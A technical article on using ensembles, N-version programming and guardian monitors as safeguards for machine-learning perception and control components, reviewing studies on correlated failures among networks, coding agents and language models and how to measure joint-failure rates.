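The majority vote did worse than the best network because the two weaker ones could outvote it. On a three-way split, the system also used the answer from AlexNet, the least accurate of the three. The weighted average reduced the errors from about 118 to 101. Severe errors fell proportionally more, from 17 to 11, but these numbers are small, and when Gao and colleagues divided the test set differently, the drop was only from 16 to 14.

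Their weighted vote counts votes rather than averaging probabilities. EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.573, more than the other two networks combined, so the three-network system always gave EfficientNetB0's answer. On the second division of the test set, the system's results are identical to EfficientNetB0's in every column.

In *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, Tabbara and Sibai (2024) trained safety filters for cars, which check each planned control action and change it if it looks unsafe. They trained the filters on simulated traffic accidents, using two pretrained vision networks and three training methods, with five filters for each combination. A majority vote among all 30 filters recognised 81 percent of the unsafe actions and 77 percent of the safe ones, an average of 79 percent. Five filters that shared one vision network and one training method averaged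 72 percent, and a typical single member averaged 71 percent. Almost all the gain therefore came from mixing vision networks and training methods, and very little from random initialisation. The best ensemble still missed nearly one unsafe action in five.

To test unfamiliar conditions, Tabbara and Sibai trained filters on four simulated towns and tried them in three others. With one training method, the majority vote's error rate on actions was 10.7 percent lower than the average member's in the familiar towns and 9.4 percent lower in the new ones. With another method, it was only 2.4 and 0.9 percent lower.

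Another design runs the members in sequence. In Aldomà, Brando and colleagues' *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a second network estimates whether the first classifier's answer on a traffic sign is right. If the estimate is below 0.9, the image goes to another classifier, which was trained on the images rejected at the first stage. After three such stages, the system rejects the remaining images. The first classifier alone was wrong on 37.5 percent of the 12,630 test images, while the whole system was wrong on 7.9 percent and rejected 28.0 percent.

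According to the published counts, the system rejected 2,596 of the 4,738 images that the first classifier got wrong, corrected 1,188 and answered 954 wrongly. It also rejected 937 images that the first classifier had right, a 7.4 percent loss of availability, and introduced 49 new errors. If the system had stopped after the first stage, it would have rejected 41.7 percent of the images and been wrong on 5.5 percent. The later classifiers therefore reduced rejections but slightly increased the residual hazard.

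Of the answers the system accepted, 11 percent were wrong, which is far too many for most safety uses. The first classifier was a very small network, while EfficientNetB0 correctly classifies about 98 percent of the same kind of images without rejecting any. The experiment is good evidence that the queue works as designed, but it doesn't show how much the queue would improve a strong network's results.

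### Would one larger network do as well?

Between 2017 and 2019, deep ensembles gained a reputation as the best simple protection against distribution shift. In comparisons on shifted data, their probabilities were less overconfident than those of other methods. The natural explanation seemed to be that training forces the members to agree only where there is training data, so disagreement should reveal unfamiliar inputs.

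Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested this explanation on image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). Members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But disagreement was nearly the same on familiar and shifted images for which the members' average uncertainty was equal. Disagreement had risen because each network's predictions had become less certain, which can be measured with a single network.

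They also compared an ensemble of four copies of ResNet-18 with one wider network. The ensemble and the wider network had almost the same error on both the original test images and a newly collected set. They mostly improved on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the original set and 0.76 on the new one. Like single networks, ensembles of different architectures did no better on shifted data than their accuracy on ordinary data would predict.

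*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) proves that, for a simplified type of model with more parameters than training examples, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Deep networks are more complex, but they behaved similarly in the paper's experiments.

Later results fit this more modest view. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) finds that a deep ensemble of ResNet-18 networks still beats one ResNet-18 on both clean and heavily corrupted images. This doesn't contradict Abe and colleagues, whose single network was larger. The benefit depends on the type of network. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studies networks that process linked data, such as molecules. Ensembles of these networks improved the probability given to the correct class by less than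 1 percent, compared with roughly 20 percent on classic image tests. They did no better under distribution shift.

The ability to reject outputs when members disagree is a weak reason to build an ensemble from copies of one architecture. A single network already has a confidence score that can be thresholded for the same purpose, and the results of Abe and colleagues suggest that disagreement adds little to it. Kirsch also found that as networks get wider, their copies disagree less, even when accuracy stays the same. In his small digit-recognition networks, disagreement still separated familiar from unfamiliar images slightly better as width grew, but an engineer who replaces the members with larger ones would have to set the rejection threshold again.

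The case for an ensemble over one larger network is stronger when the members differ in kind. A radar can detect an object that a camera network would miss, however large the network. An ensemble that runs on separate computers can also keep working if one of them crashes. A larger network isn't always better, either. Tabbara and Sibai trained single filters with eight to ten times as many parameters as one ensemble member, and these recognised only 39 to 57 percent of unsafe actions, perhaps because they overfitted a small dataset. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, since it can be difficult to train one larger network to match an ensemble.

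A fair test of a deep ensemble as a safeguard compares it with one larger network that rejects its least confident answers. Both should reject the same share of inputs, and the one with the lower residual hazard is the better safeguard. Hardly any of the studies above report this comparison.

### Adversarial inputs

An ensemble gives some protection against an attacker who knows only one of its members. An input altered to fool that member may not fool the others, but it often does, because networks trained for the same task tend to have similar weaknesses. An attacker who knows all the members can alter an input to fool their combined output, and can treat an ensemble that averages probabilities as one larger network.

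Gao and colleagues tested their traffic-sign ensemble with two attacks. The weaker attack, which changes the image in a single step, lowered the weighted average's accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. The stronger one, which refines the change over ten steps, lowered it from 98.4 to 62.2 percent. Individually, the three networks fell to between 47 and 57 percent under the same kind of attack. The ensemble's severe errors rose from 14 to 48.

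Even this advantage may be overstated. With the published weights, the weighted vote always repeats EfficientNetB0's answer, yet it scored 60.7 percent under the strong attack while EfficientNetB0 alone scored 55.5 percent. The ensemble was therefore probably not tested on the images computed to fool EfficientNetB0, and its test may have been easier.

### Computing and delay

An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train as one network and needs M times the memory, in addition to the extra computation for every input. If the members run in parallel on separate processors, the delay is the slowest member's running time plus the time for the vote. deVadoss and Artzt point out that the members must also work on the same input, so the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones before starting the next frame.

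BatchEnsemble uses fewer computing resources than a full deep ensemble because its members share most of their weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* reports that on images its members behave almost like one network. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that on tabular data it performed nearly as well as a full deep ensemble, even under distribution shift. The image result is the relevant one for a vision system.

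Another way to reduce computation is to run the full ensemble only when it seems necessary. Tabbara and Sibai used two single filters and ran a 30-member ensemble only when they disagreed, which happened for 22 percent of the actions. The share of unsafe actions recognised fell from 81 to 76 percent, because the ensemble was not run when both filters made the same mistake. This method also reduces only the average computation. The computer still has to be fast enough to run all the members on every frame, since in fog the two filters might disagree for minutes at a time.

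## Measure how often the models fail together

The benefit of an ensemble depends on how often its members fail on the same input, which is called a *common failure*. If members failed independently, an engineer could predict the rate of common failures by multiplying the members' error rates. Two networks that are each wrong on 1 percent of inputs would then both be wrong on one input in 10,000. Real programs and networks usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

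### Why isolated teams still fail together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published the model in 1985. Imagine all the versions of a program that different teams might write for one task, or all the networks they might train. Let t(x) be the share of these versions that fail on input x. Two versions from teams that never had any contact each fail on x with probability t(x), so both fail on it with probability t(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use,

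P(both fail) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t).

E[t] is the average error rate of a version, so two versions that failed independently would fail together at a rate of (E[t])². The true rate is higher than this by the variance of t, unless all inputs are equally hard, in which case the variance is zero and the rates are equal. Isolating the teams doesn't prevent these shared failures, because they come from inputs that are hard for every team.

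Suppose 10 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1 and never on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 percent of all inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.1 percent of inputs, ten times the 0.01 percent predicted if their failures were independent. A majority of three fails when at least two versions fail, which has probability 3t² − 2t³ on an input where each version fails with probability t. This is 2.8 percent on the hard inputs, or 0.28 percent over all inputs.

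| Share of inputs on which … fail | If failures were independent | With shared hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| one given version | 1% | 1% |
| both of two | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| at least two of three | 0.03% | 0.28% |
| at least three of five | 0.001% | 0.086% |
| all three of three | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

The majority rows are worst cases because they assume that the failing versions give the same wrong answer. A system that requires all three versions to agree would let through at most 0.01 percent wrong answers but would reject 2.7 percent of inputs.

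For an odd number N of versions, the majority fails with probability

E[ Σ C(N, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ], summed over all k greater than N/2,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k versions out of N. As N grows, the majority becomes almost always right on inputs with t below one half and almost always wrong on inputs with t above one half. Voting can therefore do harm. If 1.25 percent of inputs each defeat 80 percent of versions, a single version fails on 1 percent of inputs, and a majority of three fails on 1.12 percent.

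Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that have to use different methods. Method A now has its own difficulty function t_A(x), and method B has t_B(x). Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the result as a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[t_A] E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so forced diversity can make joint failures rarer than they would be if the methods failed independently. Suppose fog affects 10 percent of inputs and a camera network fails on a tenth of those, while metal clutter affects a different 10 percent and a radar network fails on a tenth of those. Each network fails on 1 percent of all inputs, but they never fail together. This works only if different inputs are hard for each method. Ghanem points out that the covariance cannot be negative when a single difficulty makes both methods more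 likely to fail. Distance might be an example, since a faraway pedestrian covers few pixels and returns a weak radar echo.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The classic measurement of common failures is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

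They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 percent.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs, a difference of roughly 100 standard deviations. At least three programs failed on 704 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of them. Using programmers from different universities did not prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures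 would have been less than one.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another fail on 37 of the same inputs. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and blamed a poor grasp of geometry. Four programmers also compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unreliable when the computer rounds numbers. That fault caused common failures on only eight inputs. Since a shared mistake doesn't always make programs fail together, an engineer has to count the common failures rather than the shared mistakes.

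Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson complained that some critics had misstated what they did. Their original paper had already answered several likely objections. Most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them wrote a program that shared several faults with others. The programs had only 327 to 1,004 lines, but a project would probably duplicate only small, critical parts of its software. The researchers had tested a single application, and they claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by assuming that versions fail independently, not that it fails.

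Les Hatton's reply accepts that failures are correlated but argues that redundancy may still be worthwhile. The 1986 data support him. From the published counts, a single program failed on an average of 702 of the million inputs. If a trio fails whenever at least two of its members fail, the average trio failed on 37. A single program therefore failed about 19 times as often as a trio, although the average trio would have failed on only about one input if the programs had failed independently.

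### Repetitions with coding agents

Cost used to be the other main objection to N-version programming, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce. This has revived interest in the method.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs on their own. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, and asked each model for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case acceptance test. The table compares their results on one million inputs with those of 1986.

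| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Common failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Common failures, if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Mean failures of a single program | 702 | 387 |
| Mean failures of a voting trio | 37 | 131 |

Observed common failures were 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986. But voting helped less, reducing the mean by a factor of three instead of 19. This may be because many programs failed on the same inputs. The published figures fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Any trio that includes at least two of the 18 would fail on all 419. Such trios make up about 31 percent of the total, so the average trio would fail on 131 of these inputs, which matches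 the reported mean. On those inputs, t(x) would be 18/48, or 0.375, and a vote among three would reduce the chance of failure only to about 0.31.

Most of the improvement in the mean came from outvoting a single bad program. The worst program's 10,469 failures account for 218 of the average 387 failures per program, and in a trio its two partners can correct most of them. The share of systems with no failures changed less, from 56 percent of single programs to 68 percent of trios (11,844 of the 17,296 possible). Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy, but on these figures its advantage over a well-tested single program is doubtful. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 1.5 percent chance of passing 10,000 more random tests, so a longer acceptance test would have removed nearly all the faulty programs.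 Such a test requires a reliable way to check the answers, though, which a vote doesn't need.

The main mistake was again geometric. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using different programming languages did not prevent this mistake. The Python, Rust and Pascal groups each had 419 common failures among their own programs. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 had both programs fail on exactly the same inputs.

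In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 small programming-contest problems instead of implementing one specification. The models used five programming languages and three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For example, programs that fail six and five of 30 tests should share one failure. About 66 percent of program pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary tests, and about 72 percent did on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

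A program counted as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. On that measure, the average program scored 0.88, majority votes of three programs scored 0.90, and majority votes of five scored 0.91. Voting achieved 43 to 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, but only 24 to 27 percent when all the programs came from the same model. Varying the programming language had a small effect, and varying the prompt had almost none. The best pair of models scored 0.97, while the stronger model of that pair scored 0.98 alone.

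Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on its layout. The programs looked diverse because they failed in 16 different patterns, but a different set of tests might have shown much more overlap.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

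When two models fail on the same question but give different answers, a vote at least reveals the disagreement. It is more dangerous when both choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

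Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But buying from different companies doesn't ensure that models differ. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for company and, where known, architecture.

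Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by chance. The measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

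Observed agreement is computed from the probabilities that the models give to each option. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A κ of zero therefore means no more agreement than chance, and a κ of 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that κ was higher among the more accurate models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The two studies used data from the same HuggingFace leaderboard, so they are not fully independent confirmations.

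In programming, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinct failures, perhaps because they avoided the simple errors that weaker models shared. The measures also differ, since two models can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. An engineer therefore cannot assume that newer, better models will make an ensemble more or less diverse, and has to measure the diversity on the task at hand.

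In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 language models 305 multiple-choice questions written for the study and reviewed by legal experts. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. The vote beat eleven of the 15 models, and the average model was right on about 75 percent. If the models had failed independently at the same error rates, the vote would have been right on about 98 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote often missed it because the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

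Problems with the questions caused some of these shared failures. Two of the hardest questions required the text of a resolution that the models had not received, and one had an error in an answer option. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no rule for combining the models' answers could recover the missing accuracy without knowing the correct answers, but they report results only for a simple majority vote. A vote among the best few models, or one weighted by accuracy on other questions, might have done better.

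Evidence of this kind is thinner for image classifiers. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained small classifiers on 2,000 photographs and tested them on 500. The errors of two convolutional networks that differed by one layer were strongly correlated with each other, but only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model, such as random forests. Li and colleagues deliberately left the models unoptimised, so the result may not apply to the accurate networks that an engineer would deploy.

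### Measuring the joint-failure ratio

The measurement requires a *probe set*, a collection of inputs with known answers that no member has trained on, in the same proportions as in use. Engineers run every member on every input and record who failed and with what output. If the probe set has n inputs, models A and B fail on n_A and n_B of them, and both fail on n_AB, then

joint-failure ratio = observed / expected common failures = (n × n_AB) / (n_A × n_B).

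Ghanem calls the same kind of quantity the coincident-failure ratio. The ratio is expected to be 1 if the models fail independently. A higher value means they fail together more often than that, and a lower value means they do so less often.

Suppose model A is wrong on 400 of 20,000 images and model B on 300. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to fail on 400 × 300 / 20,000 = 6 images. If the engineers find 60 such common failures, the ratio of observed to expected is 10. Suppose also that the target is at most one common failure in 1,000 inputs. Multiplying the two error rates gives 0.3 in 1,000, which would meet the target, but the measured rate is 3 in 1,000, three times the limit.

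The usual way to find a confidence interval is the *bootstrap*. A program draws 20,000 images at random from the probe set, with replacement, and recomputes the ratio. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. For the counts above, the interval is roughly 8 to 12. If many images come from the same landing approach, the program has to draw whole approaches instead of single images, or the interval will be too narrow.

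A probe set that is too small can make two models look independent. If each fails on one input in 1,000, independence predicts one common failure in a million inputs, so a test on 10,000 inputs will probably find none. By the 3/n rule, finding none shows only that the common failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which could still be 300 times the rate independence predicts. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could be large enough to justify assuming independence at aviation's reliability targets.

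The ratio is also hard to compare between pairs of models with different accuracy, because its maximum depends on their error rates. The maximum is 3.3 for two models that are each wrong on 30 percent of inputs, and 100 for two that are each wrong on 1 percent. It is therefore useful to report the share of A's failures on which B also fails, which is 15 percent in the example with 60 common failures.

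Pairwise ratios are not enough to measure how often an ensemble of three or more members fails. In the 2026 coding-agent experiment, the overall ratio was lower than in 1986, but voting helped less because many programs shared the same failures. Engineers should count the inputs on which the ensemble gives a wrong answer under its actual voting rule, and compare the upper confidence limit of that error rate with the target. If the members failed independently, the error rate for a majority of three would be p_A p_B + p_A p_C + p_B p_C − 2 p_A p_B p_C, where each p is one member's error rate.

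### When the ratio is high

The engineers should first check the labels of the common failures. If an image has the wrong label, all the good models will appear to fail on it. The example has only 60 images to check. The engineers should also check a sample of the other images, because a wrong label can also hide a common failure.

They should then calculate the ratio separately for each condition, such as daylight, low sun and rain. In the Eckhardt and Lee example, the ratio is 10 over all inputs but exactly 1 within the hard inputs, because only the difficulty of the inputs links the models' failures. If low sun is the hard condition, engineers can collect more training images of it or, if the system can detect it reliably, exclude it from the operating domain. A ratio that stays high within every condition may mean the models share a more specific weakness, such as a gap in their training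 data or a misleading instruction to the people who labelled it.

Replacing a member is more likely to help if the new one differs in whatever causes the shared failures. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the pair of models with the least correlated failures achieved 59 percent of the possible gain with three versions and 69 percent with five, compared with 43 to 44 percent for ensembles in general. If engineers try many combinations and keep the one with the lowest ratio, part of its advantage will be due to luck, so they should measure that combination again on a new probe set. They also need new inputs after retraining the members on the failures they found.

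If common failures usually involve only some of the ensemble's members, engineers can switch to requiring all members to agree, reject the output when they don't, and accept the lower availability. If all members give the same wrong answer, only another source of information can catch the error.

If none of this brings the measured failure rate down to the target, the ensemble is not a sufficient safeguard. The best single model may then be the better choice, as it was in the programming and Colombian law studies, and the engineers can use the saved computing power for a different kind of check.

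## Build a guardian for a perception or control component

A guardian can catch an error that every member of an ensemble makes, provided it relies on different information. Dario and colleagues sort guardians by what they check. Operational design domain (ODD) monitors check the operating conditions, out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors check whether the input is unlike the training data, and out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors check the primary model's internal values and output.

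### Rules for the operating conditions

A rule check compares measurements with fixed limits. For the runway detector, it works as follows:

1. Before the network processes an image, read the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and its roll, pitch and yaw from motion sensors.
2. Calculate the distance to the runway and the vertical and sideways angles of the approach path.
3. Accept the image only if the distance is 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, the descent angle is 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, the sideways angle is at most 4 degrees, roll and yaw are at most 10 degrees either way, and pitch is between −8 and 0 degrees.
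4. Otherwise reject it.

Such a program is attractive mainly because it is simple enough to verify. The hard part is turning a safety goal into a rule that can be checked against sensor data. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system, which should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser scanner measures the distance to both but can't tell them apart, so a rule based on the laser alone would have to stop the car for everything. A camera image shows the difference, but nobody can express it as limits on pixel values.

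### Quantile limits on the image

The simplest input check learns the normal range of a few image properties. The version that Dario and colleagues used has four steps:

1. For every training image, calculate the brightness, the colour saturation, the entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a smooth curve over a bounded range, to the values of each property.
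3. Choose a small share, such as 1 percent, and set limits that cut off that share of extreme values.
4. In use, calculate the same four properties for each new image and reject it if any of them is outside its limits.

This requires no examples of failures. But the limits can reject more than their designer intended. If each of the four cuts off 1 percent at both ends, together they should reject at most 8 percent of images that resemble the training set. In the test by Dario and colleagues, they rejected 19 percent of the undamaged images. Those images showed runways that were not in the training set, so normal differences between airports may have triggered the alarms.

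### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Much of the research on guardians treats an unusual input as if it were a wrong prediction. Joris Guérin and three co-authors objected to this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), and Dario and colleagues build on their argument. In that argument, a model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is right, which overlaps only partly with the set of familiar inputs.

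The difference is large in practice. When Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to their test images, the detector was right on 71 percent of them, but the quantile limits rejected 95 percent. With medium frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong on 39 percent of images, but the limits rejected only 19 percent, about the same share as they rejected without the blur. They caught 16 percent of the errors, slightly fewer than rejecting 19 percent of the images at random would have caught.

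Properties such as brightness also carry little information about what an image shows. Ferreira and colleagues mention an overturned truck, and people in winter clothes in front of a pedestrian detector trained on summer images. Images of either could have normal brightness and edges.

### Box abstraction of internal features

A guardian that aims to predict errors directly can use the network's internal values. Thomas Henzinger, Anna Lukina and Christian Schilling published the box abstraction method in 2020. For an object detector it works like this:

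1. Run the trained detector on the training images and record the values in its last layer before the output for each object it detects.
2. Keep only the values from correct detections.
3. Sort them into clusters of similar values.
4. For each cluster, note the lowest and highest value of every feature. These limits form a "box" in the space of features.
5. In use, accept a detection only if its values lie inside one of the boxes.

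Suppose there are only two features. In one cluster of correct detections, the first feature ranges from 2 to 4 and the second from 5 to 6. In another, the ranges are 7 to 9 and 1 to 3. A new detection with the values 8 and 5.5 lies outside both boxes, so the guardian rejects it, although each value is normal by itself. A single box around all the data would have accepted it. Using more, smaller boxes catches more errors but also causes more false alarms.

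The engineers don't have to retrain the detector for this. Similar guardians reject low-confidence outputs or check for inconsistencies, such as an object that disappears for one frame and then returns.

### The runway-detection study

In April 2026 Dario and colleagues reported a test of all three guardians on one detector. They adapted YOLOv5-n, a small and fast object detector, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with exactly one runway per image. They counted an output as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. A correct box had to overlap the true one by at least 0.7, stricter than the usual 0.5. The detector alone was wrong on 20.2 percent of the test images.

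The rule check and the quantile limits screened each image before it reached the detector, and box abstraction checked the result. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Guardian | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain of random rejection at the same rate | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
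| Rule check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 | 19.6% |
| Quantile limits | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 | 19.9% |
| Box abstraction | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 | 18.1% |
| Rule check and box abstraction | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 | 17.7% |

Together, the three guardians cut the residual hazard roughly in half, from 0.202 to 0.105. But they accepted only 59 percent of the images, and the detector was still wrong on 17.7 percent of those. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left a residual hazard of about 0.120, so most of the improvement came from using the detector less often.

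Only box abstraction was clearly better than chance on its own. It caught about 88 errors, while random rejection would be expected to catch 47. The rule check caught about 102 compared with an expected 92, and the quantile limits caught about 91 compared with 85. Both of these differences are small enough to be luck. The rule check's weak result is surprising, because Dario and colleagues had trained the detector only on images from inside the approach cone. The detector was wrong on 22.4 percent of the test images outside the cone and 19.6 percent of those inside. The check might have caught more errors on images from much further outside.

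Adding the quantile limits to the other two guardians raised the availability cost from 0.203 to 0.311 and left the error rate among accepted outputs unchanged. The limits are therefore worth adding only if they help with damaged images, which Dario and colleagues tested separately. They made 15 damaged copies of the test set by applying five kinds of damage (brightness changes, defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, fog and noise) at three levels each.

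The quantile limits reduced the residual hazard to zero on six of these copies, but only by rejecting every image in five of them and 99.8 percent in the sixth, which had the lightest noise. Without a guardian, the detector would have been right on 68 percent of the images in that sixth copy. Dario and colleagues consider such losses acceptable because this kind of damage is rare, which is reasonable if the fallback can manage the whole landing. On six of the other nine copies, the limits caught fewer errors than random rejection.

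The limits can still be worthwhile when damaged images are mixed with normal ones. If one image in ten had the heaviest noise and the rest were undamaged, the limits would have a safety gain of 0.119, compared with 0.072 for random rejection at the same rate.

Box abstraction did badly on noisy images. At the heaviest noise level, it rejected 46 percent of the correct outputs and only 6 percent of the wrong ones. A likely reason is that the detector often found nothing, which left the guardian no detection to check. This may also have happened on undamaged images. The published precision and recall imply an average of about 0.90 detections per image, so the detector must have found nothing on at least a tenth of them. That would be about half of its errors. The published figures don't quite fit together, though, since the recall of 0.781 implies an error rate of at least 21.9 percent.

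A simple rule could catch these errors, because one runway is always in view inside the operating domain, so an empty result must be wrong. The software that calculates the aircraft's position would also detect the missing box, so this kind of error is less dangerous than a box in the wrong place. The published residual hazard counts both equally.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability their guardians achieve is not yet sufficient for use in safety-critical systems.

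### Other guardians by the same measures

In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) present SPROUT, a guardian that needs no access to the primary model's internals. It calculates several measures of uncertainty, such as the entropy of the class probabilities, how well a separate network can reconstruct the input, and whether other classifiers agree with the answer. A second model then uses these measures to decide whether to reject the output. For tabular data, Khokhar and colleagues trained this second model on more than 13 million predictions from 26 datasets, then tested it on datasets not used in training.

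In the best reported case, a simple linear classifier was wrong on 22.63 percent of the records in SDN20, a collection of network traffic that includes attacks. SPROUT rejected 22.64 percent of the outputs, including every error and almost no correct outputs. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, it reduced the error rate of the image classifier AlexNet from 16.69 to 3.28 percent. But it caught only a small share of the errors on two other image collections, Flower and FER2013, so an engineer can't assume it will work as well on a new task.

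SPROUT relies heavily on other classifiers. In the image version, agreement with five other networks accounted for 48 percent of the second model's decisions, by a standard importance score. It is therefore close to an ensemble with a learned rejection rule, and it makes classification four to five times slower. For tabular data, the classifiers it uses include XGBoost, which is usually much more accurate than a linear model. A fair comparison would also report XGBoost's error rate when used alone.

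A medical example started with a much lower error rate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model labelled 1,000 brain scans and got 34 wrong. The guardian withheld 18 answers, 12 of which were wrong. Withholding 18 at random would be expected to catch fewer than one error. The guardian missed the other 22 errors, and with numbers this small, the true share of errors caught could be anywhere from 21 to 52 percent.

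Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a guardian whose rules people can read. It learns these rules from weather, type of road, time of day and image quality. One rule marks the detector as unreliable on clear nights on city streets when the image is dark and has little contrast. Such rules help engineers describe the operating domain, but the guardian improved safety very little. Its safety gain on missed objects was 0.0175, which left a residual hazard of 0.397. The gain was zero for the most important misses, those of a stopped car ahead.

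Salvi and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that their guardian is safer than the alternatives. They attribute its low safety gain to testing only in conditions where the detector is reliable, but the detector was wrong on about 40 percent of those images, so the guardian had many errors to catch. Their comparison with other guardians is also doubtful, because the detector's implied error rate differs from row to row. The guardian that decides at random appears to reject 51 percent of wrong outputs and only 39 percent of correct ones, which is very unlikely with about 2,300 images.

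| Primary model and guardian | Inputs rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain of random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway detector, all three guardians | 40.8% | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |
| Linear classifier on SDN20, SPROUT | 22.6% | 0.226 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.051 |
| AlexNet on Food-101, SPROUT | not stated | 0.134 | 0.033 | not stated | not stated |
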